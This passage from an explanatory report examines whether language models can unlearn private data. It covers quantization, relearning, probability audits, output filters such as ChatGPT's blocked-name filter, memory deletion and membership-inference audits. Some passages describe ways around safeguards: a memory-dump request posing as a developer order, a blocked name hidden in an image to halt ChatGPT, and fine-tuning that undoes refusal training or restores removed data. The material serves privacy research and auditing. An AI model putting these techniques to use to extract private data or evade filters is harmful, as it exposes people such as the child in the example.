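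A Harry Potter book is also long, widely copied and easy to name in a request, while the child's records are short and scattered, and the family may not know about all of them. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that people cannot see what a model has memorized about them. Their requests may leave out some of those facts, and unlearning then tends to affect only the facts on the list. The requests may also include facts the model never learned, in which case the company damages the model for no benefit.

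Some newer tests more closely imitate personal data on the web. *LACUNA* (2026) mixes 9,674 invented profiles, written to resemble personal details online, into further pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. It then targets email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licenses for unlearning. But the researchers also added questions and answers about the profiles so that the model would memorize them well, which developers don't do for ordinary web pages such as a school newsletter.

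### How rounding can undo the change

Companies often round a model's weights before deployment so that it runs faster and needs less memory. Engineers call this quantization. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give the usual formula. For a block of weights stored with N bits each, every weight w becomes

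Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.7 and N is 4, the step Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both values round to 0.4, so the edit disappears. With 8 bits the step would be about 0.006, and the two weights would round to different values. A change from 0.44 to 0.46 would survive even with 4 bits, because it crosses the midpoint and rounds to 0.5. But unlearning methods keep their edits small to protect the rest of the model, so coarse rounding cancels many of them.

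Wang and colleagues found that unlearned models kept on average about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of the forgotten MUSE news articles, but had about 54 percent after rounding to 4 bits. Di Gennaro and colleagues found an even sharper reversal on the MUSE books. Rounding raised the score for word-for-word reproduction from 0 to 49 under NPO with a retain loss, and from 0 to 71 under a simplified version of NPO. These reversals happened without an attack. A company could cause one by unlearning a text, testing the full-precision model and then deploying the rounded one.

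Some methods avoid this failure. Under margin self-correction, the wording score stayed below 1 on the books and rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 on the news articles. Rounding further lowered RMU's scores for the forgotten texts, by between about a fifth and a half. Wang and colleagues also reduced the problem by simulating the rounding of sensitive weights during unlearning and changing only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For one version of NPO on the news articles, this lowered the knowledge score after 4-bit rounding from 51.4 to 34.3, close to that of a retrained model, but it also lowered the score for knowledge worth keeping from 48.2 to 37.2.

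Rounding may matter less for short personal details. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding alone recovered little private information. A different test on the same models recovered much more.

### Private details that remain in the probabilities

Hu and colleagues created 400 fictional people, each with a birth year, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 8 billion, until each could repeat every detail exactly. They then used five unlearning methods to remove one kind of detail for a few people at a time. Acting as auditors with full access to the weights, they examined the probabilities behind the models' answers.

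After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, one model answered postcode questions with nonsense. A normal test would have counted the removal as perfect. But the model's probabilities still revealed about 97 percent of the forgotten postcodes, because training had made the correct characters so unlikely that they stood out. A model retrained without the records showed no such pattern.

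The 97 percent figure covers five people and counts matching characters, so it does not mean that 97 percent of the postcodes were recovered in full. Results for the other details also suggest that the information was still recoverable. One method trains the model to answer such questions with a refusal like "I don't know." On blood types, that model's answers were about as accurate as random guesses among the eight possibilities, but when the auditors looked past the refusals, they recovered the correct type about 90 percent of the time.

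NPO resisted the audit better. The auditors recovered little more than they could get by querying the model directly, probably because NPO stops lowering the probability of the right answer before it becomes conspicuously low. A broader search still came closer to the unlearned postcodes and insurance numbers than random guessing did, so some trace of them remained in the model.

The test requires the model's weights and a good idea of what the answer looks like. Anyone who downloads a published model has the weights, but someone using a hosted chatbot does not.

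### Relearning from a few examples

A little more training may also restore information that a model seemed to have forgotten. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PrivUn*, using real contact details from the Enron emails. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on these details and on news articles, then applied 19 unlearning methods. In the main test, they gave the methods only a fifth of the private records, because a company can rarely find them all.

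The researchers counted how many contact details each model revealed when asked directly, when given examples with the question, and after fine-tuning on 50 examples. The table covers the records that the methods had received. The last column gives each model's score on questions about the news articles, where higher is better.

| Model | Direct question | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
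|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Training to prefer another answer | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

The four methods in the table do very well when tested only with direct questions, but fine-tuning brought NPO almost back to the level of the original model. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the usual format of company email addresses, so some correct answers will be guesses. The retrained reference model provides a baseline for this effect. After three passes through the 50 examples, it reached 13.1 percent and NPO reached 56.8 percent, so most of the difference must come from information that was still in the NPO model's weights.

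Gradient ascent and RMU had ten passes, so comparing them with the reference is less fair to them. RMU in particular may have removed nearly as much as retraining did, but its news score fell by more than two thirds, so a company could hardly have deployed the resulting model.

Chen and colleagues found that most methods changed the model's last layers and left the middle ones largely as they were, a general pattern they call shallow forgetting. Lee, Kim and Jo examine this more directly in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) by copying hidden states from an unlearned model into the original. If the original can still produce the forgotten fact from the hidden states of a given layer, the unlearned model has kept the fact at that layer. They found that some unlearned models still contained facts that no longer appeared in their outputs, and that the depth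 of removal varied with the type of question even for a single method.

Relearning requires either the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. Someone who wanted the child's details from a downloadable model might fine-tune it on other issues of the same newsletter. Relearning can also happen by accident. Sondej and colleagues cite earlier studies in which brief fine-tuning on separate, even harmless, text from the same field restored the removed knowledge in most unlearned models. If the company unlearns the newsletter item and later fine-tunes the model on school texts, it should test for the child's details again.

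### Questions that reach a fact indirectly

A user may be able to recover unlearned information without access to the weights or any further training. Qian and colleagues tested six methods on three models with questions that ask about an unlearned fact indirectly, through another fact. For example, a model might no longer name the school a child attends but still correctly name the town where the child goes to school.

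Forgetting here means the percentage drop in accuracy from the original model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a method that subtracts the weight changes learned from the unwanted text scored 63.5 percent on questions that chain two facts together, but only 27.6 percent on questions that reason backward from a false premise. No single type of question was hardest for every method and model. The facts came from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, so the exact figures may not apply to facts about private people. Still, a company that tests only direct questions will probably overestimate how much it has removed.

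### A method that resists relearning

Sondej and colleagues think that most unlearning fails because it changes the wrong part of the model. They split the weight changes computed from a forget set (the text to be unlearned) into directions and ranked these by strength. In texts about dangerous biology, the strongest directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and to common words such as "the." Ordinary text also relies on these directions, so changing them harms the whole model. Fine-tuning also restores them most readily. The 50 strongest of the directions analyzed received 34 percent of an attacker's changes and 33 to 41 percent of the changes made by existing unlearning methods.

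RepSelect weakens these directions before it updates the model. It multiplies the change along each direction i by λ_min / λᵢ, where λᵢ is the strength of direction i and λ_min is the strength of the weakest direction in the selected group. The change along a direction 20 times as strong as the weakest is therefore reduced to a twentieth of its original size. Only about 6 percent of RepSelect's changes fell in the 50 strongest directions.

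The team compared RepSelect with five common methods on three models of up to 15.7 billion weights. They stopped each method once it had disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text by the same small amount. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it for ten passes on related material that didn't include the test questions. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the other methods. On the biology questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answers a probability of 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 after the attack.

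These multiples look large partly because the competing methods achieved so little. On a dataset about animal abuse, one of RepSelect's reductions was only 13 percent per token, although this adds up over a long answer. The datasets also limit what the result means for the child. Two contain hazardous knowledge and two contain harmful tendencies, such as flattering users. Only one, RWKU, concerns real individuals, and it covers facts that models have already learned about them, so it skews toward people with many web pages. The team used only biology and animal abuse to test resistance to examples in the prompt and to an attacker who knows how RepSelect works.

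RepSelect is good evidence against the claim that unlearning can never withstand relearning, but it doesn't yet show that a company can remove a private person's street from a model. None of the 19 methods in *PrivUn* matched the retrained reference model after fine-tuning while keeping the model useful. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) found that no tested version of three other methods passed its audit. The third premise of the pessimistic argument, that only retraining removes a person's data, is therefore unproven as a general rule, but it fits most of the results on personal details so far.

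### Many requests on one model

Most experiments remove a single forget set once. A company with millions of users would receive requests all year, and each removal would start from weights that earlier removals had already changed. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) removed texts from Llama 3 8B by gradient ascent in *FIT to Forget*. A single removal did little harm, but after 25 requests in a row the model had lost much of its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep.

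Overlapping requests make this worse. If 20 families ask the company to remove the same newsletter, each of the 20 rounds of training makes the model less likely to produce the newsletter's everyday words as well as the children's names. The team's method, FIT, first filters out repeated passages, while trying to keep those that differ only in a name. It then chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request and changes only the most relevant layers. The team tested FIT on models of up to 14 billion weights, with up to 300 successive requests, and reports that the models kept their general abilities well. Earlier studies typically tested fewer than ten requests. However, the texts used to test FIT were synthetic, and 300 requests is still a small number for a popular chatbot.

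The company could also process requests in monthly batches. This would mean 12 adjustments a year and would roughly fit the GDPR's normal deadline. But each batch would have to remove far more data at once, with more risk of damaging related knowledge.

That risk is hard to predict. In *PrivUn*, private records that nobody had asked to remove became about as hard to retrieve as the ones in the request, and fine-tuning restored both to about the same level. Removing one record affected another when the two required similar changes to the weights, and who had emailed whom did not predict the effect. This side effect is harmless or even welcome for other private addresses, but it would be a nuisance if removing the child's street also made the model forget the school's public address.

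### Keeping the data in order to remove it

A forget loss normally needs the text the model should forget. If the company has already deleted the 40 chats, as an erasure request demands, it has nothing to compute the loss on. It could unlearn first and delete the chats afterward, but it would need them again if a test failed or if it discovered that another model had been trained on them. Keeping a copy for those cases would leave the parent's request partly unfulfilled.

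Some methods don't need the original text. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) questions the model about a person and builds a substitute forget set from the answers. *Confess What You Know* also doesn't need access to the pretraining data, and its results approach those from an ideal forget set on several measures. A substitute set has an advantage for the newsletter item because it can include facts the model learned from copies and retellings nobody found.

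It can only include what the questions bring out, though. A street name that appears only after a particular sentence may never come up, and the model may invent details that the company then wastes effort removing. The company also needs the child's name to ask the questions, so it must keep at least that much personal data until the work is done.

### What developers promise

In the published terms discussed in earlier sections, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not promise to unlearn an individual's data from a deployed model.

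This does not prove the companies never do it. If a chatbot stops giving the child's street after the parent reports the response, the parent cannot tell from its answers whether the company adjusted the weights or blocked the output. The parent would have to ask the company, and should also ask whether it tested the version of the model it deploys.

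## Blocking outputs and deleting data outside the weights

If the company can't remove the child's street from the weights, it can still stop its chatbot from telling users the street. It can also delete the chats stored outside the model.

### How a product blocks an answer

The simplest way to block outputs is with a list of names. A program checks each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and ends the exchange if it finds a listed name. The list can also include passages, so the program could stop any answer that shares 50 consecutive tokens with the newsletter item. This check is quick because the 300-token item has only 251 runs of that length. But a user could get around it by asking for a summary, and an answer could still reveal a five-token street name, which is too short to trigger the check.

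A developer can also train the model to refuse, though it may refuse only when asked in certain ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in users' earlier chats, then tried to extract the codes from chatbots with access to those chats. GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code when the request posed as a developer's order to dump its memory, but it often revealed one when asked plainly.

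Other methods change the model's input. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes one called ICUL, which adds examples before each request. These examples pair the data to be forgotten with altered answers, and other data with correct answers. ICUL works without access to the weights, but only while the examples stay in the prompt.

### Checking and rewriting answers

A second language model can often recognize a paraphrase that a fixed list can't. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model as a verifier.

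1. The chatbot drafts an answer under an instruction to reveal nothing about a named person.
2. The verifier scores the draft y. If the score V(y) reaches a threshold λ, the user receives the draft.
3. If the score is too low, the chatbot receives the verifier's reasons and writes a new draft.
4. After at most T rounds, the user receives the best draft so far, even if it never reached the threshold.

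To choose T, the developer runs the procedure on sample prompts and counts how many rounds each one needs. With 99 samples and a tolerated failure rate α of 10 percent, T is the 90th smallest count. A new prompt drawn in the same way as the samples is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it needs more than T rounds at most 10 percent of the time. This gives the guarantee

Pr[V(y) ≥ λ] ≥ 1 − α

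If the verifier misjudges at most a share ε of answers, the probability that an answer is truly acceptable is still at least 1 − α − ε.

The guarantee is an average over prompts that resemble the samples. A neighbor who wants to find the child's street will choose prompts that work, and can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of getting an unacceptable answer, ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one. The guarantee also covers only the model's answers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that the method doesn't erase anything from the weights and can't protect against someone who has direct access to them.

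Within those limits, the method works well. On questions about famous people, a Gemma model with 12 billion weights originally reproduced 72.6 percent of the wording of the true answers. The verifier cut that to 5.9 percent, compared with 47.9 percent after negative preference optimization and 31.7 percent after gradient ascent. Across all tests, 80.7 to 96.4 percent of answers reached the threshold, against a target of 90 percent. The reported delays imply that a question about a person the model is meant to forget takes about 26 seconds longer to answer.

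The verifier also handled reworded and translated questions. Questions with synonyms took 5.6 rounds on average and questions in other languages took 3.7, compared with 4.9 across all nine kinds of adversarial question. But although a verifier's weights may already contain many facts about a celebrity, it can't recognize a private child's street unless the company supplies it. The researchers' template for rating answers includes the true answer.

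### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended any conversation involving the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and lists five other blocked names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been imprisoned for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal. The filter was therefore probably meant more to block false statements than memorized text.

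OpenAI said a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake and removed the block. A New York Times report, republished by Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, quotes the company as saying ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor on the list, said he had never asked for this.

A name filter blocks everyone who shares the name. As Ars Technica points out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also hides information that the public has reason to know. Blocking Hood's name suppressed the false story about him, but also the fact that he was the whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct, and Turley complained of being "effectively erased."

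The filter was harder to get around by rewording, because an output filter can catch a name however the user phrases the request. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that the filter stopped ChatGPT even when a user wrote the name backwards and asked it to read the name from right to left. An output filter would still miss an answer that gives the child's street without the name, for example if the user asked about "the ten-year-old who won the school's swimming race." It would also miss the name in another alphabet unless the list included that spelling.

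The block didn't apply to OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models, so those companies' products could still output the names. Filters also can't restrict people who download a model's weights and run them themselves. A model trained to refuse keeps that behavior when it is downloaded, but further training can undo it.

People can also exploit filters to disrupt a chatbot. A prompt engineer hid David Mayer's name in faint type inside an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. A website could have kept ChatGPT from reading its pages by including a blocked name.

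A company could avoid much of the harm to namesakes by blocking only answers that combine the child's name with the street or the school. This would also leave harmless or newsworthy facts about the child unblocked, but the company would have to store more of the child's details.

### What OpenAI offers people who object

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lets anyone, with or without an account, ask that certain information about them stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The person must argue that the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The form asks for links to chats that show the information, detailed reasons and proof of identity.

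OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It generally gives more weight to removal when the information is about someone who was a child when it was created or published, which would help the parent. On the page, OpenAI directs "erasure" and "objection" requests to this form, but it offers only to keep the data out of responses. It doesn't explain how it does this or whether the weights change.

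The form is separate from the company's other privacy options. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* lists "Do not train on my content" and "Delete my ChatGPT" as separate choices in the same portal, so a parent may need to make several requests. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, completed 98 percent of them at least in part and took less than 72 hours on average. That speed is plausible for deleting stored data but far too fast for retraining a large model for each request.

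The newsletter item may also reach users through web search, even if the model has memorized none of it. CNIL, France's data protection authority, warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that people can mistake information from a search or a connected database for something the model contains. The parent can check this by repeating the question with web search switched off. If the street no longer appears, the web page is the more likely source, and the parent can ask the websites to remove it.

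Suppression meets only one of the parent's five demands, that the model stop outputting the data, and only in products where the block works. The company can still collect more data about the child, keep the chats and train on them again. Suppression also doesn't remove whatever the weights have retained.

### Keeping a list of people to forget

Like excluding the child from later crawls, blocking requires the company to keep the child's details, in this case for as long as it runs the model. This is in tension with the GDPR's principle of data minimization, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires. A list of blocked details would also be valuable to a thief, because it would show what people most want to hide. CNIL accepts that people may have to supply extra details to distinguish themselves from others with the same name, but says the organization may use those details only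 to handle their requests.

Scrambling the list protects it from thieves but again limits the filter to exact matches. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter on what an AI agent tries to write into its memory. The filter keeps only a keyed hash of each deleted secret, which is a code that only someone with a secret key can compute from the text. A changed capital letter or an extra space defeats the match. A verifier that recognizes paraphrases needs the child's details in readable form.

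General rules avoid much of this problem. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that the French authority prefers rules against generating personal data to blacklists of people who have made requests. A chatbot that never gives a private person's home address would protect the child without storing their name, as well as children whose parents never wrote to the company. But a general rule works best for recognizable types of data. It would be hard to write one that blocked this child's swimming time and still let the chatbot discuss sports results.

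### What a company can delete outright

Without retraining the model, a company can find and delete data that a chatbot product stores outside the weights. Chatbots often search stored text before they answer. The product splits documents or old chats into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then uses an index of these embeddings to find relevant chunks and add them to the prompt. Some products also cache recent answers, and AI agents may keep summaries of what a user has told them.

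Deletion is difficult because systems copy data from one store to another. Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when a deletion succeeds in one place but the information survives elsewhere. In their example, an old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached answer, where it remains after someone deletes the record. It can also return to stores the company has already cleaned, for example when an engineer restores a backup or rebuilds an index from an old copy. A chat left in the queue for the next training run could put the address into new weights.

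The same survey describes an experiment that tried to remove medical information from a model's weights and memory together. After deletion, the memory search returned none of the targeted records, but the model still correctly answered 73 percent of the questions about them. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, but an empty search result doesn't show that the information is gone from the weights.

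To measure how much deleted information survives in summaries, Saleh and colleagues gave an agent an invented secret, let the system build a summary, and then deleted only the original message. A single question still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, and never from matching agents that hadn't received it. Even when only separate parts of the secret remained, three models reconstructed it in 62 to 99 percent of cases.

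Chen and colleagues found a lower recovery rate, about 20 percent, probably because their summaries kept only key facts and often left out the secret, while Saleh and colleagues' summaries copied messages word for word. But the rate was roughly the same before deletion, so deleting the original message had not affected the copies in the summaries. In both studies, recovery fell to zero when the deletion also covered the summaries. Saleh and colleagues' system had a complete record of which messages had gone into each summary, but a real product may not.

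A deleted fact can also be inferred from messages that never state it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together imply them. For example, bookings and dinner plans might reveal a confidential deal. After the researchers deleted every message that stated a secret, models given the remaining related messages could still identify it in 85 to 99 percent of cases. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model, left 39 to 76 percent of the secrets recoverable, although deleting the right five would always have been enough.

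The assistants' own answers made the deletion look more successful than it was. In one design, after the first deletion, they identified only 17 to 29 percent of the secrets through their normal search, but 97 to 99 percent when given the surviving messages directly. For the child, this is a reason to delete whole chats instead of single sentences. The parent's own chats about school runs and swimming lessons may still reveal where the child lives, so it's safer to delete everything in the account.

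### A deletion sequence for the child's chats

The survey's general procedure for removal suggests the following order for the 40 chats.

1. Take the chats out of the queue for future training, and pause any program that summarizes them. Otherwise new copies may appear during the deletion.
2. Find every copy and derivative, including training datasets, answers that reviewers rewrote, memory summaries, search indexes, caches and backups. This has to come before deletion, because the company may need the wording of the chats to find copies that it has unlinked from the account.
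3. Delete the chats, attached files and dataset copies. If the company plans to unlearn the chats or repeat the fine-tuning without them, it should first settle which records it needs for that work and when it will delete them.
4. Delete every summary that drew on the chats and write a new one from the remaining records. Remove the matching embeddings and index entries, and clear the cached answers.
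5. Tell outside processors to do the same. Keep a short list of random chat identifiers, without names or text, so that engineers can repeat the deletion if they restore a backup.
6. Ask the chatbot about the child in a new session, with web search off, and inspect the stores directly. Repeat both checks after the next index rebuild or restored backup.

The newsletter item needs similar treatment if the company keeps its own copies of web pages for the chatbot's search. If the chatbot searches the live web instead, it may find the item as long as the school or any of the three other websites keeps it online.

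## How anyone could verify that data was removed

Suppose the company tells the parent that its current model contains nothing from the child's chats or the newsletter item. The parent may want to know whether the company ever trained on them, whether it has since removed them, and whether anyone outside the company can prove either. If the chatbot recites the newsletter item, the company almost certainly trained on it and has not removed it, but the parent learns very little if the chatbot doesn't recite it.

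The company can check whether it used a text by searching its training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of an open model's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words. A search like this would find the copies of the newsletter item, but not retellings. Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so they have to test the models instead.

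### From a loss to a membership test

Membership inference usually starts with the loss. For a text x and a model with weights θ, the tester computes the average loss per token, ℓ(x; θ). Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss may mean that the text was in the training set. It may also mean that the text is easy to predict, as much of a school newsletter is. A better score allows for this by using a reference model with weights θ′, trained without the text:

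s(x) = ℓ(x; θ′) − ℓ(x; θ)

The tester then picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, called the ROC-AUC or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

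A test can have a good AUC and still be useless for accusing a developer of training on a text, because the AUC also counts thresholds at which the test flags many texts that weren't in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore proposed measuring how many training texts a test catches while wrongly flagging only a small share of other texts, such as one in a thousand. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard, and their own test, LiRA, did about ten times better. LiRA compares the model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the text and some without.

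### How well the tests work on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because the tester has to train the reference models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. When they trained each model in a single pass on the amount of text that a common rule recommends for its size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. But for a model with 140 million weights, ten passes through the recommended amount raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797, and one pass through a much smaller dataset gave an AUC of 0.753.

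Hayes and colleagues used a test to infer which texts were in one model's training set. Of the 1,000 texts classified as training data with the most confidence, 287 were not in the set. The other 713 were, but extracting them from the model would have been impractical, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

Tests that need less compute do no better on larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of them on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, after matching texts from the training data with texts outside it for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68, raised by curated math problems, which were much easier to detect than other data. One of them, which adjusts the loss for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, averaged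 only 0.59 on pretraining data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42.

Banaei and colleagues tested membership inference under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. For reference, they used the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. An outsider would not have such a reference for a commercial model.

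The table covers documents that the model saw once. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs a tester needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | Not reported |
| Checkpoint from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
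| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. One exposure lowered a document's loss by an average of 0.0221 per token, which would make the full text of a 300-token newsletter item about 750 times as likely. But the effect varied so much between documents that the test could rarely tell whether a particular one had been used in training.

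Repetition makes the trace much clearer. The test detected 6 percent of scientific papers after one exposure, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. Later training weakens the trace. Documents inserted early in the training stage had lost at least 79 percent of their peak effect by its end. The further training that turns the model into a chatbot, however, left 89 percent of the average effect.

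The child's 40 chats form a collection larger than 13, but the tester would also need comparable chats that the company did not use. The parent could offer chats that the child wrote after the opt-out, but the child would be older by then and might be asking about different things, which can make the test unreliable. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. The model had become better at predicting scientific papers in general, and this effect was larger than that of seeing any one paper. Similarly, a model trained on other children's chats would probably get better at predicting this child's chats without having seen them.

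### Why a high score doesn't prove that a company used a text

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no membership test of this kind can convince a judge. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag a model trained without the text. If D is the training set without the text x, and the test flags a model f when its score T(f, x) falls in a range S, the false-positive rate is

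Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], for models f trained on D

To measure this, the accuser would have to train models on D with the company's own procedure. An outsider doesn't have the data or the procedure, and could hardly afford the training.

For comparison, testers usually run the test on texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training data ended. But newer articles mention newer events. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a simple classifier can therefore tell old texts from new ones without using the model, so a high AUC on such groups doesn't show that the test detects training.

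Unpublished drafts of the same text avoid the difference in dates but create another problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and that a developer later removed every excerpt of the book from its training data. The model will still assign the real book a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it has learned about Harry Potter from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. The classmate's blog post could mislead a test of the newsletter item in the same way. If the child's real street ranks above 999 invented ones, the model has very probably learned the street, but the ranking doesn't show which text was the source.

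Similar texts also cause errors in both directions. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, and points out that an accused company could show this in court to discredit the auditor. Conversely, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a lightly edited training text can keep its sensitive information but no longer match the original. A test could then correctly find that the school's version was not in the training data, even though the model had learned the child's details from an edited copy.

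The argument by Zhang and colleagues applies to outsiders, but a company can train the missing comparison model, at least for a short training stage, as Banaei's team did for OLMo 2. The main obstacles to testing ordinary text are therefore access and cost. Outsiders can avoid these obstacles by preparing their text before publishing it.

### Markers planted in advance

Suppose the school adds a random nine-digit code to its newsletter page where no reader will notice it. After the model comes out, a tester measures the model's loss on the real code and on 9,999 other random codes. The tester concludes that the model was trained on the page if the real code is among the ten with the lowest loss. The chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percent.

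In general, if the publisher draws the marker at random from a set 𝒳 and the test requires it to rank among the top k, then for a model trained without it

false-positive rate ≤ k / |𝒳|

where |𝒳| is the number of possible markers. Whatever the model is like, at most k markers can be in its top k, so a random draw lands there with a probability of at most k / |𝒳|. The proof needs no comparison model. It does require that nothing in the training data depends on the marker, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend meaningless strings that nobody would quote.

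Markers have to occur often enough for the model to learn them. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for random-looking strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. They could reliably detect strings that had occurred at least 90 times. A marker in one newsletter item is not enough, but a school could put the same marker on every page of its website.

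Researchers have also developed less conspicuous markers. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method where an author rewords a text several times, giving each version its own hidden statistical pattern, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions across many texts, it has probably trained on them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes hiding a cue and a reply in a text as invisible characters. An auditor then puts the cue in a prompt and checks whether the model produces the reply.

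Markers could also show whether a company honors its opt-out setting. A consumer group could open a few hundred accounts, switch off training and type the same random code into many chats. If a later model ranked the code near the top, that would be strong evidence that the company had trained on chats it promised to leave out. An ordinary rank could mean that the company honored the setting, that a privacy filter removed the code, or that the model didn't learn it. The group would also need access to token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show.

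None of this helps with data already in a model, because the child's chats and the newsletter item contain no planted marker. Markers are also a poor test of removal, because a company that knew the marker could make the model unlearn it and leave the rest of the page in the weights.

### An audit that failed correctly retrained models

A common test of unlearning uses membership inference to compare the removed records with records the model has never seen. Testers treat an AUC near 0.5 as a sign that the model has forgotten the removed records. Gulati and Wunder checked whether this test gives the right answer in cases where that answer is already known.

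The researchers used two datasets, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books), and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. In each of three runs, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, of which 200 formed the forget set. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on only the other 800. These retrained models had not been fine-tuned on the forget set, so a sound test should have given them an AUC of about 0.5. The researchers decided beforehand to accept values from 0.45 to 0.55.

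| Dataset | Llama 3.2 1B, retrained | Qwen2.5 1.5B, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

An AUC far below 0.5 is as bad a sign as one far above it, because in both cases the test separates the two groups. On BookMIA, the usual test would therefore have indicated that a company had failed to delete records even though it had retrained its model correctly.

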